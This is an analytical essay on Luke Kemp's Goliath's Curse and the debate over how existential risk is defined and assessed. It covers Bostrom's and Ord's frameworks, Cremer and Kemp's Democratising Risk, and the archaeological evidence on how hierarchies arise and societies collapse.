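# Luke Kemp's Goliath's Curse and the critique of technology-centred existential risk

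## Kemp's book and the account of existential risk it disputes

Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) is a history of societal collapse from the origins of the human species to the near future. Viking published it in Britain in July, and Knopf published it in the United States on 23 September. Part One covers the period from the first humans to the first states, and Part Two covers the empires of the past five thousand years. Part Three, titled "Endgame", covers nuclear weapons, climate change, artificial intelligence (AI) and the prospect of global collapse.

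Kemp works in existential risk studies, the academic field that deals with human extinction and global catastrophe, and is one of its critics. He came to it through climate diplomacy. In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020), an interview with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, he traced his interest to the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, which he attended with a student delegation and where he saw how easily power politics could derail an agreement. His doctorate in international relations, at the Australian National University, dealt with how to make international agreements work without the United States. He has also taught economics and human geography. CSER listed him as a research associate in 2020. Publishers' pages from 2025 disagree about his title, but NDIAS's *Luke Kemp*, a profile from his 2023–24 fellowship at the University of Notre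 Dame, lists him as a "research affiliate", as does Penguin's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), the page for the paperback.

Kemp argues that societies built on domination undermine themselves. Elites gather wealth and power, weakening the society until it cannot withstand a shock. The same concentration of power, he argues, now produces weapons, emissions and machines that could end the human species as well as the political order. He calls such a society a "Goliath", a collection of dominance hierarchies that control energy and labour. A dominance hierarchy is a social ranking based on the ability to impose penalties, including violence. He prefers the word to "civilisation", which he thinks is too kind to rulers who sacrificed young women or crucified slaves. He uses "societal collapse" to mean that a society's political, economic and other power structures break down together, relatively quickly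 and lastingly. The end of a state or dynasty, which is common, is not enough by itself.

Early in the book, Kemp complains that studies of global risk, his own field, tend to become a checklist of nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and AI, and that researchers then look for a technical solution to each. He grants that this is useful but calls it short-termist. In 1950, nuclear weapons were the one well-known global risk. Diplomats later cut the stockpiles by about 80 per cent, but states still went on to new arms races, some of them in algorithms and drones.

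### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His paper *Existential Risks* defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Existential risks are global in scope and "terminal" in intensity, meaning that the victims either die or permanently lose the chance of the life they aspire to.

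Existential risks therefore differ from other global disasters in their permanence, and suffering is not directly part of the definition. Bostrom counts a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. He does not class a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk either. He adds that an endurable disaster may still be horrible, but that from the standpoint of the species even the worst wars and plagues so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

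Deciding what would curtail humanity's "potential" requires some account of what that potential is. In 2002 Bostrom described that potential in terms of posthumanity, a condition in which people have used technology to go far beyond present human capacities. One of his four classes of existential disaster, "crunches", covers futures in which human life continues but never reaches that condition. Under this scheme, humanity could survive indefinitely in its present form and still have suffered an existential disaster. Cremer and Kemp later objected to this inherited view in *Democratising Risk* (2021), calling it the "techno-utopian approach".

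The paper also contains an early version of the checklist. Bostrom ranked possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by likelihood, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living third, ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. He left out biodiversity loss and the build-up of air pollution as too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. His analysis did go beyond machines, since his entry on nanotechnology is largely about arms races and why rivals who foresee one may still fail to stop it.

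A decade later, Bostrom (2012) revised the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013. An existential risk was now one that threatened either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to ruin, drastically and for good, its chances of "desirable future development". The definition leaves open who judges what is desirable. It counts extinction only if it is premature, and Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can matter to a decision.

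Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave the shortest version in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Besides extinction, he includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia. Even a disaster that killed most people alive would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Kemp treats the fall of the Western Roman Empire as a standard case of societal collapse, but it was not an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

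Bostrom and Kemp also disagree about method. Bostrom held that trial and error is useless against existential risks, since nobody would survive an error to learn from it, and that institutions formed by experience of ordinary disasters may not be suited to them. Kemp calls the history of collapse the most relevant historical phenomenon we can learn from. In the 2020 interview with CSER he acknowledged that there is no record of human extinction to consult, and he offered the collapse of large complex systems, whether ecosystems or societies, as the closest analogue. His approach depends on how close that analogue is, which is hard to establish.

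### Why extinction weighs so much

Bostrom and Ord both give extinction a weight that can look out of proportion to its likelihood, because they argue from expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An unlikely outcome can therefore count for more than a likely one if enough is at stake, and on this argument extinction puts at stake the lives of everyone who might live later.

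Using Bostrom's round figures, an Earth that stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time has room for about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. A policy that lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then have an expected benefit of 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup>, or a hundred million lives. Bostrom concludes that on many theories of value even quite small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

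Philosophers have generalised this kind of reasoning into strong longtermism, the view that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose what has the best expected effect on the far future. One can reject this view in several ways, for instance by denying that anyone loses out when possible people never come to exist, or by discounting benefits in the far future. Besides the multiplication, Ord argues that extinction would be a terrible harm to people now living and a betrayal of what earlier generations built. A reader who rejects strong longtermism could accept both points.

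The calculation also assumes that the risk of extinction will eventually fall. If it stayed at one in six every century, humanity would survive for about five more centuries on average, and nearly all of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives would never come about. Ord expects the dangerous period to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either acquire the necessary restraint or destroy itself. Whether the danger passes depends in good part on institutions, so Kemp's warning that humanity is doomed in the long term unless it deals with the drivers of arms races matters even if one accepts Ord's argument.

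### Ord's estimates and his risk factors

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from each source over the following hundred years. His estimates are the best known in the field, and they date from early 2020, before the spread of covid and the present generation of AI systems.

| Source of catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
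| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin, including dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
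| All sources | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with those of humanity, accounts for more than half of the total. Nuclear war and climate change, the two dangers with the longest record of research, together account for little more than one per cent. In a discussion of the book, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord drew a similar contrast between types of pandemic, putting the risk from engineered ones at more than three hundred times the risk from natural ones.

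Ord's estimates rest on different kinds of evidence. He can argue that the chance of extinction from natural hazards in any one century must be low because humans have survived many centuries of asteroids and volcanoes. There is no comparable record for AI or engineered viruses, so those figures are his considered judgement. He warned readers against taking the numbers as objective or precise, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a researcher who posts as MichaelA (2020) admired the book but found even that margin surprisingly narrow, since uncertainty about the order of magnitude may remain after all the research. MichaelA also could not tell whether the one in ten for AI includes systems that do what a malicious or power-hungry owner wants, or only systems that escape their owner's control, which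 is a large ambiguity in a dispute about concentrated power.

In estimating the total, Ord assumed that humanity would come to take these dangers seriously and respond. He thought the risk under business as usual was about twice as high.

Ord also recognises "risk factors", which raise the probability of existential catastrophe from other sources. The risks in the table, by contrast, could cause it directly, as an engineered virus might by killing everyone. His leading example of a risk factor is war between great powers, which could prompt states to build worse weapons and would wreck the cooperation on which safety depends. A risk factor is measured by how far total existential risk would fall if the factor were as low as possible. If, to use invented figures, the total were 17 per cent but would be 15 per cent with no prospect of great-power war, that prospect would contribute two percentage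 points, twenty times what Ord assigns to nuclear war as a direct cause.

Ord gave the idea enough weight that his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues has a separate section on it. Inequality, oligarchy or a broken international order could all enter his scheme as risk factors, so Kemp cannot fairly say that the scheme has no place for them. He can still object that readers remember the table, which leaves these factors out and gives them no figures of their own.

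### The four parts of risk

Disaster researchers divide risk differently. They distinguish the hazard, which is the harmful event, from exposure, which is who and what lies in its way, and vulnerability, which is how easily the event harms them. Many add response, meaning the good and bad effects of the measures people take against the hazard.

The eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland in April 2010 involved all four. The hazard was moderate, and a ranking of the world's volcanoes by the size of their likely eruptions would have put this one far down the list. But the wind carried its ash into some of the busiest airspace in the world, so exposure was very high. Jet engines can fail in ash, and travellers and shippers of perishable goods were vulnerable because they had few alternatives at short notice. Authorities responded by closing the airspace over much of Europe for about six days,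 which kept aircraft out of danger but also caused most of the economic damage.

An analysis is hazard-centred if it lists dangerous events or technologies and gives little attention to exposure, vulnerability and response. Ord's table is such a list in form, although his figures take account of how he expects people to respond. But a single figure cannot show how much of the danger lies in the weapon and how much in the society that has to withstand it. Kemp argues that concentrated power creates hazards, because competing states and companies build the weapons and burn the fuel. He argues that it also makes societies more vulnerable to shocks.

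Others also want to widen the analysis. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the field's history into three waves: a transhumanist one in the 2000s, a longtermist one tied to the effective altruism movement, and a recent one that borrows from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Beard has co-written research with Kemp, so this history does not come from a neutral party. Still, Beard and Torres do not claim that the later waves have replaced the earlier ones, and they note that many scholars have moved between them.

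### A short chronology

Bostrom published his first definition of existential risk in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Ord, who worked there, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. That September Kemp recommended it to newcomers, among other introductions, but advised reading them all with "a pinch of salt" because the field had not yet agreed on what an existential risk was. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp argued publicly that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose. In November 2023 the ecologist Marten Scheffer, as first author, published a statistical study of ageing states with Kemp and others in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Kemp was by then working on *Goliath's Curse*, which NDIAS announced for 2024 and which went on sale in Britain in July 2025.

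## The conceptual case: how existential risk is defined and assessed

Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* while working inside the field they were criticising, Cremer at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER. Their moral objection is that the field's founders wrote one picture of a good future into the definition of existential risk. They also object to the field's methods for assessing risk, which they consider cruder than those used by climate scientists and disaster planners. Finally, they fear that governments could do great harm in the name of preventing extinction.

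Open Book Publishers issued the paper as a book chapter in 2024. Cremer and Kemp added a list of highlights and pointers to other chapters on democracy, but left the wording of their account of the techno-utopian approach almost unchanged. The highlights are blunter than the 2021 abstract, where they wrote that existing approaches "perhaps even run the risk of increasing harm". In the highlights, they write that the field "currently poses a high level" of response risk, meaning that its remedies could do more harm than good.

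### The reception on the Effective Altruism Forum

Cremer announced the paper in December 2021 on the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and pays for much of the research on existential risk. By then, Cremer and Kemp had reached their 28th version and heard from more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had sought out as likely sceptics. Cremer wrote in the post that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the work, and that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders such as Open Philanthropy, a foundation which made many of the field's grants. The two said they did not know whether that fear was warranted.

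Several funders replied in the comments. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, said he was sorry and offered to fund critical work on longtermism. A grantmaker whom others called Nick wrote that such criticism would not count against people in his grant decisions. Another commenter said that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These replies are evidence of what funders intended, but researchers may still have censored themselves. Cremer came to think that Open Philanthropy might be behaving well while people lower down the hierarchy acted as if it would not.

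It later emerged that Émile Torres, by then a fierce public critic of longtermism, had written an early draft with Kemp. Neither the paper nor the post had mentioned this. Cremer explained that she joined the project in December 2020, that she and Kemp parted from Torres over content and tone, and that the people who opposed publication had not known about the earlier collaboration.

The most prominent critic of the paper's substance, a commenter called Rubi, thought Cremer and Kemp had taken on too much and often cited a source or two to say that a case existed instead of making it. Cremer replied that the paper should be read like a research agenda. It takes a clear position on a few matters, such as democracy and better risk assessment, and lists open questions on the rest. Rubi answered that anyone who calls a question open must first check whether somebody has already answered it. That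 seems right, and it matters more for some of the paper's arguments than for others.

### Three pillars and who believes in them

Cremer and Kemp present the techno-utopian approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual writers fit more or less closely. Its first pillar is transhumanism, the view that using technology to move beyond present human bodies and minds has value. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, regardless of who enjoys it or when they live, so that creating a happy person counts as a gain. The third is strong longtermism, which gives priority to the far future. On this outlook, the future could hold enormous numbers of posthuman lives, and losing them would be a catastrophe that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent.

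In his later work, Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as humanity's failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that physics allows. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find it odd that this definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without much technical progress. The example does not show that Bostrom considers the two outcomes equally bad, but people who would be content with the second cannot use his definition to describe what they want to avoid.

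Their evidence that the outlook is unrepresentative is thinner. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In another, from 2007, 90 per cent of 760 respondents from the World Transhumanist Association were men. Neither survey measures public opinion, and the authors say that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises. They also grant that an unpopular view may be true. They worry that a small group has gained influence over decisions that affect everyone, and point out that a report by the UN Secretary-General had taken up the idea of existential risk.

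One commenter in Cremer and Kemp's thread replied that Benjamin Lay, Bentham and Mill had also held minority views, on slavery, animals and women, and had been right to press for changes in policy. Another answered that Bentham argued against his own privileges, while billionaires fund and promote longtermism. A more fundamental reply is that someone can put great weight on preventing extinction without accepting any of the three pillars. Such a person might reject transhumanism, want eight billion ordinary humans to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, and value future generations at one per cent of the present one. At a century per life, that future contains eight trillion lives, which this person would count as 80 billion, or ten times the present population.

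### The circle in Ord's plan

Ord defines existential risk in terms of humanity's potential without specifying a particular future, so his definition seems to avoid the charge of partisanship. He proposes that we first reach "existential security", by minimising existential risk, and only then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what our potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that this is circular. To know whether we are secure, we need to know which events would destroy our potential, which requires some account of what that potential is, but the discussion meant to supply this account comes afterwards.

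Ord could reply that people can protect something before they agree what to do with it. Cremer and Kemp accept this in the clearest cases, because almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would close off good options on nearly any view. The reply is harder to defend for outcomes other than extinction, because calling a society dystopian relies on some values. Ord defines unrecoverable collapse as a permanent return to life without agriculture, and Cremer and Kemp ask why someone who prizes virtue, freedom or equality should abhor a long future without industry.

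Two commenters in the thread took up that question. One cited a child and infant mortality rate of 48.6 per cent, and the other observed that most pre-industrial people lived in rather unfree and unequal societies. Both give good reasons to fear such a future, but the reasons come from particular values and from history, not from Ord's definition. This circularity is a real problem for judgements about collapse and dystopia, but a minor one for extinction.

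As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject. Philosophers would study the ethics of extinction separately from the ethics of different kinds of society. Scientists would study what contributes to global catastrophe and what contributes to extinction, without having to wait for the philosophers to finish. Even some commenters who rejected much of the rest supported this proposal. Cremer and Kemp also note that journalists repeatedly misreport Ord's one in six estimate of existential risk as the chance of human extinction.

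### Looking for the one hazard

One of the paper's cases, stratospheric aerosol injection, illustrates the charge of hazard-centred analysis. This is a proposal to cool the planet by releasing particles that reflect sunlight. It would rank low on a list of hazards because the particles do not appear to threaten a global catastrophe directly. But if the world came to depend on them to mask severe warming, a nuclear war or a solar flare could stop the releases for a long time. The masked warming would then arrive within a short period and strike societies already dealing with the first disaster. Researchers call this "termination shock".

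Cremer and Kemp conclude that "is this an existential risk?" is a naive question, and would instead ask how much a process raises the overall likelihood of extinction in a particular state of the world, and by what plausible routes. They warn that a field that looks for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They suspect AI ranks above climate change partly because researchers have less data on AI and so are freer to imagine a complete path to extinction.

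That suspicion cannot settle where AI belongs. One commenter in Cremer and Kemp's thread argued that a poorly understood danger can kill as surely as a well-understood one, because speculativeness describes our knowledge of a danger rather than the danger itself. Lack of data is a reason to distrust precise comparisons between AI and climate change, whichever is ranked higher. The objection to dividing risks into "direct" and "indirect" is stronger. Another commenter, who had several criticisms of the paper, agreed that the division was crude, since an AI system might develop a superweapon, but an economy of automated systems might also gradually diverge from human interests. Ord's risk factors allow for the second possibility, though he gives priority to direct risks.

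### Technological determinism

According to Cremer and Kemp, the techno-utopian approach treats dangerous technologies as if they came from outside politics. Bostrom has conjectured that humanity will eventually acquire all important basic capabilities unless technological development stops altogether. Other writers reach a similar conclusion by arguing that states will almost certainly build anything that gives them a large strategic advantage over their competitors. Either way, researchers neglect the option of stopping a technology and turn to differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones come first.

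Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years ahead which inventions will prove dangerous. They also say it is unclear why adjusting the pace of many interlinked technologies worldwide should be easier than a ban. They cite weather modification as evidence that states can hold back. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention then prohibited hostile uses of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp think it curtailed further research.

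Rubi found it egregious that the paper called the case for differential development unclear without explaining it. The case is that a ban on a powerful technology works only if every capable state complies, and each has an incentive to cheat, whereas a vaccine or a method of detecting an attack is useful even if only one country develops it. Another commenter added that people who doubt the prospects of global government have good reason to doubt that the United States, China and Russia would all give up a profitable technology. Cremer answered that differential development lacked support in peer-reviewed research and that nobody asks other papers in the field to address every counterargument, though Rubi had asked only for the most obvious ones.

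The weather example is also weaker than it looks. A later commenter found that the source Cremer and Kemp cite also describes serious technical obstacles, so the treaty may not have been what held the research back. The commercial incentives to develop AI are also much stronger than those behind the weather research. And the charge of determinism does not fit the whole field, since many effective altruists had called for a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Cremer and Kemp note this exception and suggest that researchers do not seek a similar ban on AI because the techno-utopian future depends on it, but they offer no direct evidence of this motive.

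Events in 2026 give reason to reconsider the charge. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

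People at the centre of the industry no longer treat the pace of AI as fixed. This supports Cremer and Kemp's claim that slowing down deserved study in 2021, but makes their description of the technologists' outlook less accurate now. It does not show that slowing down works. Amodei opposes a general pause, and a delay of two or three months between models is closer to differential development than to the bans and moratoriums Cremer and Kemp had in mind. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

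### Multiplying by a very large future

Cremer and Kemp also object to how Bostrom uses expected value. They quote his example of a policy that lowers existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, given a 1 per cent chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people will come to exist. Bostrom says this reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10<sup>20</sup> lives.

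The quoted figures do not give that result. A 1 per cent chance of 10<sup>54</sup> people is an expected 10<sup>52</sup> people. The reduction in risk is 10<sup>-9</sup> × 10<sup>-9</sup> × 10<sup>-2</sup>, or 10<sup>-20</sup>. Multiplying the two gives 10<sup>32</sup> lives, a trillion times Bostrom's figure. Part of the gap comes from a change of units. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives 10<sup>54</sup> as the number of years of experience lived by computer emulations of human brains, and converts it into 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. With that correction the answer is 10<sup>30</sup> lives, still ten billion times what Bostrom states. His figure is therefore too low on his own premises, and correcting it strengthens his conclusion.

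The same tiny reduction in risk has very different values depending on the future one assumes:

| Assumed future | Probability given to it | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion people now alive | Certain | About 10<sup>-10</sup> |
| 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Earth | Certain | 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| 10<sup>52</sup> lives, as emulations | 1 in 100 | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10<sup>52</sup> lives, as emulations | 1 in a trillion | 10<sup>20</sup> |

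The policy's estimated value depends almost entirely on how large a future we imagine. If humanity stays on Earth, the policy saves an expected ten-thousandth of one life, and nobody should spend much on it. If we include the emulations, it outweighs everything else, even if we think they are ten billion times less likely than Bostrom supposed.

Philosophers call a related problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return, by magic, 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The chance that he can deliver is minute, but he can always promise enough to outweigh it. Cremer and Kemp suggest that the field set aside risks below a threshold of plausibility. In their thread, John Halstead replied that Bostrom and others like him were the first to raise these problems in the academic literature and still did much of the work on them. He added that a threshold might also imply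 that people shouldn't vote, since the chance of deciding an election is below one in ten million in most US states. But one in ten million is ten trillion times larger than the 10<sup>-20</sup> in Bostrom's example. A threshold could easily allow for voting and exclude that example, although any exact line would be somewhat arbitrary.

Many researchers avoid the problem by arguing that the risk from AI is high enough to act on without such multiplication. Cremer and Kemp think this sidesteps the problem, because it leaves open what to do about very unlikely dangers. But it is a sufficient answer for anyone who accepts an estimate close to Ord's one in ten for AI. The dispute is then about whether that estimate is any good, and Cremer and Kemp are right that its precision can make a personal judgement look like a measurement.

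### Emergency powers and the "Stomp Reflex"

If extinction is the worst thing that can happen, a government can justify almost anything by claiming to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to reassert their authority in a crisis through emergency powers. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Act helped support a lasting system of surveillance. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is a correlation, and officials may use more powers when a response is already failing. The closest precedent Cremer and Kemp give is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president alone the ability to launch them, and to surround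 them with secrecy that may have done little to limit their spread.

Their main example from the field is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the idea that continued invention may eventually produce a technology that destroys civilisation by default. It might be a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make, or one that lets a state destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. As a possible safeguard, Bostrom describes wearable "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones. State employees would monitor the tags with the help of AI and could send police to intervene before a crime.

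A commenter in the thread objected that Bostrom presents this as a hypothesis, says he does not know whether it is true, and discusses how despots or an intolerant majority might abuse such a system. The objection is fair, because *Democratising Risk* says that he "argues for the need" for extreme surveillance without mentioning that his argument depends on the hypothesis being true. Cremer replied that how readers interpret the idea matters more than what Bostrom intended. Bostrom had published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted it in a popular essay and in interviews.

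The article itself contains a better reason for concern, because Bostrom writes that in some scenarios the surveillance system would have to exist before the dangerous technology does. A government that took this seriously would have to build the system without knowing whether the hypothesis was true, so the condition offers less protection than his defenders suppose. Cremer and Kemp face a related difficulty, since someone has to enforce a ban on dangerous research and, as another commenter pointed out, enforcement also restricts personal freedom. Early bans may need milder measures than late ones, but the paper does not develop this point.

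### The case for deliberative democracy

As a safeguard, Cremer and Kemp want citizens to judge the field's proposals. They take their idea of democracy from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. In her account, a large and varied group of people with equal power deliberate and then combine their preferences, for example by voting. Policy recommendations would go through such assemblies and need the approval of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risks.

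They give three reasons. First, the future of the species belongs to everyone, so experts need strong grounds for excluding anybody's view. Second, diverse groups reason better, they say, citing models in which a diverse group solves problems more accurately than a more uniform group of individually better solvers. Third, voters restrain dangerous policies because they are unlikely to accept one that might kill many of them. Surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures.

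Some of this evidence is weaker than Cremer and Kemp suggest. They write that democracies make war less likely. A commenter in the thread replied that the research they cite concerns wars between democracies, and that studies of whether democracies fight less in general give mixed results. Another commenter, who had written a doctoral thesis on democracy, noted that many results about the wisdom of crowds assume that voters are not biased in the same direction. The same commenter expected a global assembly to cut spending on AI safety, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Even a persistent defender of the paper thought that deciding grants by consensus would rule out risky bets on neglected problems. That objection applies to research funding and is weaker against assemblies that approve or reject public policy.

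Rubi asked how a democracy would represent future generations, a harder problem that Cremer and Kemp leave unanswered. Even if all participants have equal power, people not yet born have none, although they have the most to lose from extinction or a permanent dystopia. An assembly could appoint delegates to speak for them, but it would first have to decide what future people are likely to value, which is close to the question Ord wanted to postpone.

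## The historical evidence: how dominance hierarchies arise and collapse

Cremer and Kemp had argued that the study of risk should cover vulnerability as well as hazards. *Goliath's Curse* offers a theory of where much of that vulnerability comes from. Kemp thinks rule by domination appeared late in human history and only under particular conditions.

### From foragers to Goliaths

Kemp begins with two inclinations he thinks evolution gave us, a desire for status and a hatred of being dominated. During the ice age, the second kept the first in check. People lived in bands of perhaps twenty to forty, moved constantly and could carry little, so nobody could hoard. Anyone who disliked a bully could leave. With spears and poisoned arrows, a few people could together kill even the strongest man. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa killed a hunter called /Twa in this way after he had killed three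 people, and then the men and women of the group all stabbed his body to share responsibility.

Three conditions upset this balance after the ice age. People came to depend on food that others could see, store and steal, such as grain or smoked fish. Some weapons, such as bronze ones, were costly enough for a few people to monopolise. And in some places deserts, seas or hostile neighbours made it hard to move away. A family with the best fishing ground could feed its neighbours in a bad year, call in the debt later and pay armed men to guard the stores. Where all three conditions held, as they did along the Nile, rulers could take a share of every harvest. Egypt's First Dynasty, which Kemp counts as the first state, dates from about 3100 BCE.

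Most farmers may have been worse off under such rulers, but the system still spread. *Spread of the cycles* gives an estimate that agricultural states had three times the population density of farming regions without states. These states could also feed armies, so war favoured them over their less productive neighbours and favoured large states over small ones.

The "curse" sets in later, as rulers extract more, wealth gathers at the top, and ambitious families come to outnumber the high offices available. Here Kemp's account overlaps with structural-demographic theory, which *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* traces to Goldstone and Turchin. The theory attributes political instability to the combination of a poorer populace, rivalry within an enlarged elite and a state running out of money. Such rivalry could be lethal in Rome, where 43 of 69 emperors died violently,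 according to a count in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, though the figure includes deaths in battle against foreign enemies. Corruption meanwhile drains what the state has left, until it falls to a drought or an invasion it would once have survived.

### Cahokia

Cahokia, on the Mississippi about 500 kilometres south-west of Chicago, went through much of this sequence in roughly four centuries. Maize reached the area around 900 CE. Between 1050 and 1100 the settlement grew into a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people, and at one point it had almost 200 earth mounds, the largest nearly 30 metres high. One mound contains 272 burials, many of them ritual sacrifices. One pit held 53 women, all but one aged about 15 to 25. Two men lay above them in rich graves, one with a blanket of 20,000 shell beads.

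The first signs of trouble came a few decades later, when people abandoned a farming complex that had supplied the city with grain and the inhabitants built a palisade around the centre. Within fifty years the population had halved. Just over a century after that, the site was empty, along with a region stretching hundreds of kilometres to the south-east.

The graves leave little doubt that Cahokia had a violent hierarchy, and the timing suggests that maize helped create it. There is less evidence for other parts of the sequence. Hunters in the region had used bows for centuries, so it is not obvious which weapon the rulers could have monopolised. People were evidently able to leave, which fits Kemp's view that early hierarchies were fragile because their subjects still had somewhere to go. But the remains do not show why they left, and archaeologists have also proposed droughts and a great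 flood. Kemp notes that Native Americans of the area have no stories about the city, as if they had deliberately forgotten it. Deliberate forgetting is a guess, since traditions can disappear over seven centuries for many reasons.

### How peaceful and equal were the foragers?

Kemp's theory requires a starting point without domination, because otherwise hierarchy would need no special explanation. His main evidence on violence is a 2013 survey by the anthropologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli, which covered almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 sites older than 10,000 BCE. Only six sites had any sign of violence, and the one indisputable case was Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, where 24 of 58 skeletons bore injuries. Another systematic study put violent deaths at 1.3 per cent, and an estimate based on rates in related species was about 2 per cent. Steven Pinker's well-known figure is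 15 per cent, but the anthropologist Brian Ferguson found that its list of sites contained duplicates and only one Stone Age case.

This is good evidence against the idea of permanent war, but weaker evidence for peace. Many fatal wounds never touch bone, so a count of damaged skeletons gives only a minimum for violent deaths. Kemp also says the Palaeolithic was a little safer than the modern world if we include suicide. Without suicide, his figure for today is 0.9 per cent, which is lower than either of his estimates for the ice age. Most readers would leave suicide out when asking how often people killed each other.

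Kemp notes that clear signs of rank, such as unequal houses or lavish graves, do not "unambiguously" appear until about 11,000 years ago. The qualification matters because archaeologists still disagree about what kind of society produced the graves at Sungir in Russia, where mourners buried a man and two children with more than 10,000 ivory beads some 34,000 years ago. Kemp fills gaps in the record with living foragers such as the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi. He considers them the closest analogues of our ancestors, partly because of their long presence in Africa and their similar ways of hunting and travelling. But he describes these groups as egalitarian when he chooses them, so their equality is not an independent finding.

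One critic quoted by Book Marks, a site that collects press reviews, said Kemp concedes that this first part of the book contains a lot of educated guesswork, and found the chapters on empires less shaky. The criticism seems fair, although guesswork is hard to avoid for a period without writing. The later change is better documented. *Publishers Weekly* mentions one piece of Kemp's evidence, the deformed knees and toes of early farming women who spent hours grinding grain. The bones show that farming was hard on the body, but not whether anyone forced the women to do the work.

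### What collapse did to ordinary people

Kemp argues that we mourn fallen empires partly because their elites wrote the records. When Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up around 2181 BCE, a provincial governor named Ankhtifi claimed in his tomb inscription that hungry people ate their own children. Archaeologists have found signs of drought and conflict but little evidence of mass death. They have also found that commoners' tombs became richer and more numerous. A later collection of poems, the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, complains that the poor now own tombs and beds and that servants speak freely.

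Skeletons provide a second kind of evidence. Kemp reports that people grew taller and healthier after several collapses, including those of the Bronze Age empires, and he attributes this to the end of extraction. That is plausible, but if many people die or flee, those who remain have more land each and may eat better even under the same rulers. Survivors' skeletons also do not show how many people died. Kemp also warns that people who move from a city to the countryside leave few traces, so archaeologists often cannot tell whether a population moved away or died.

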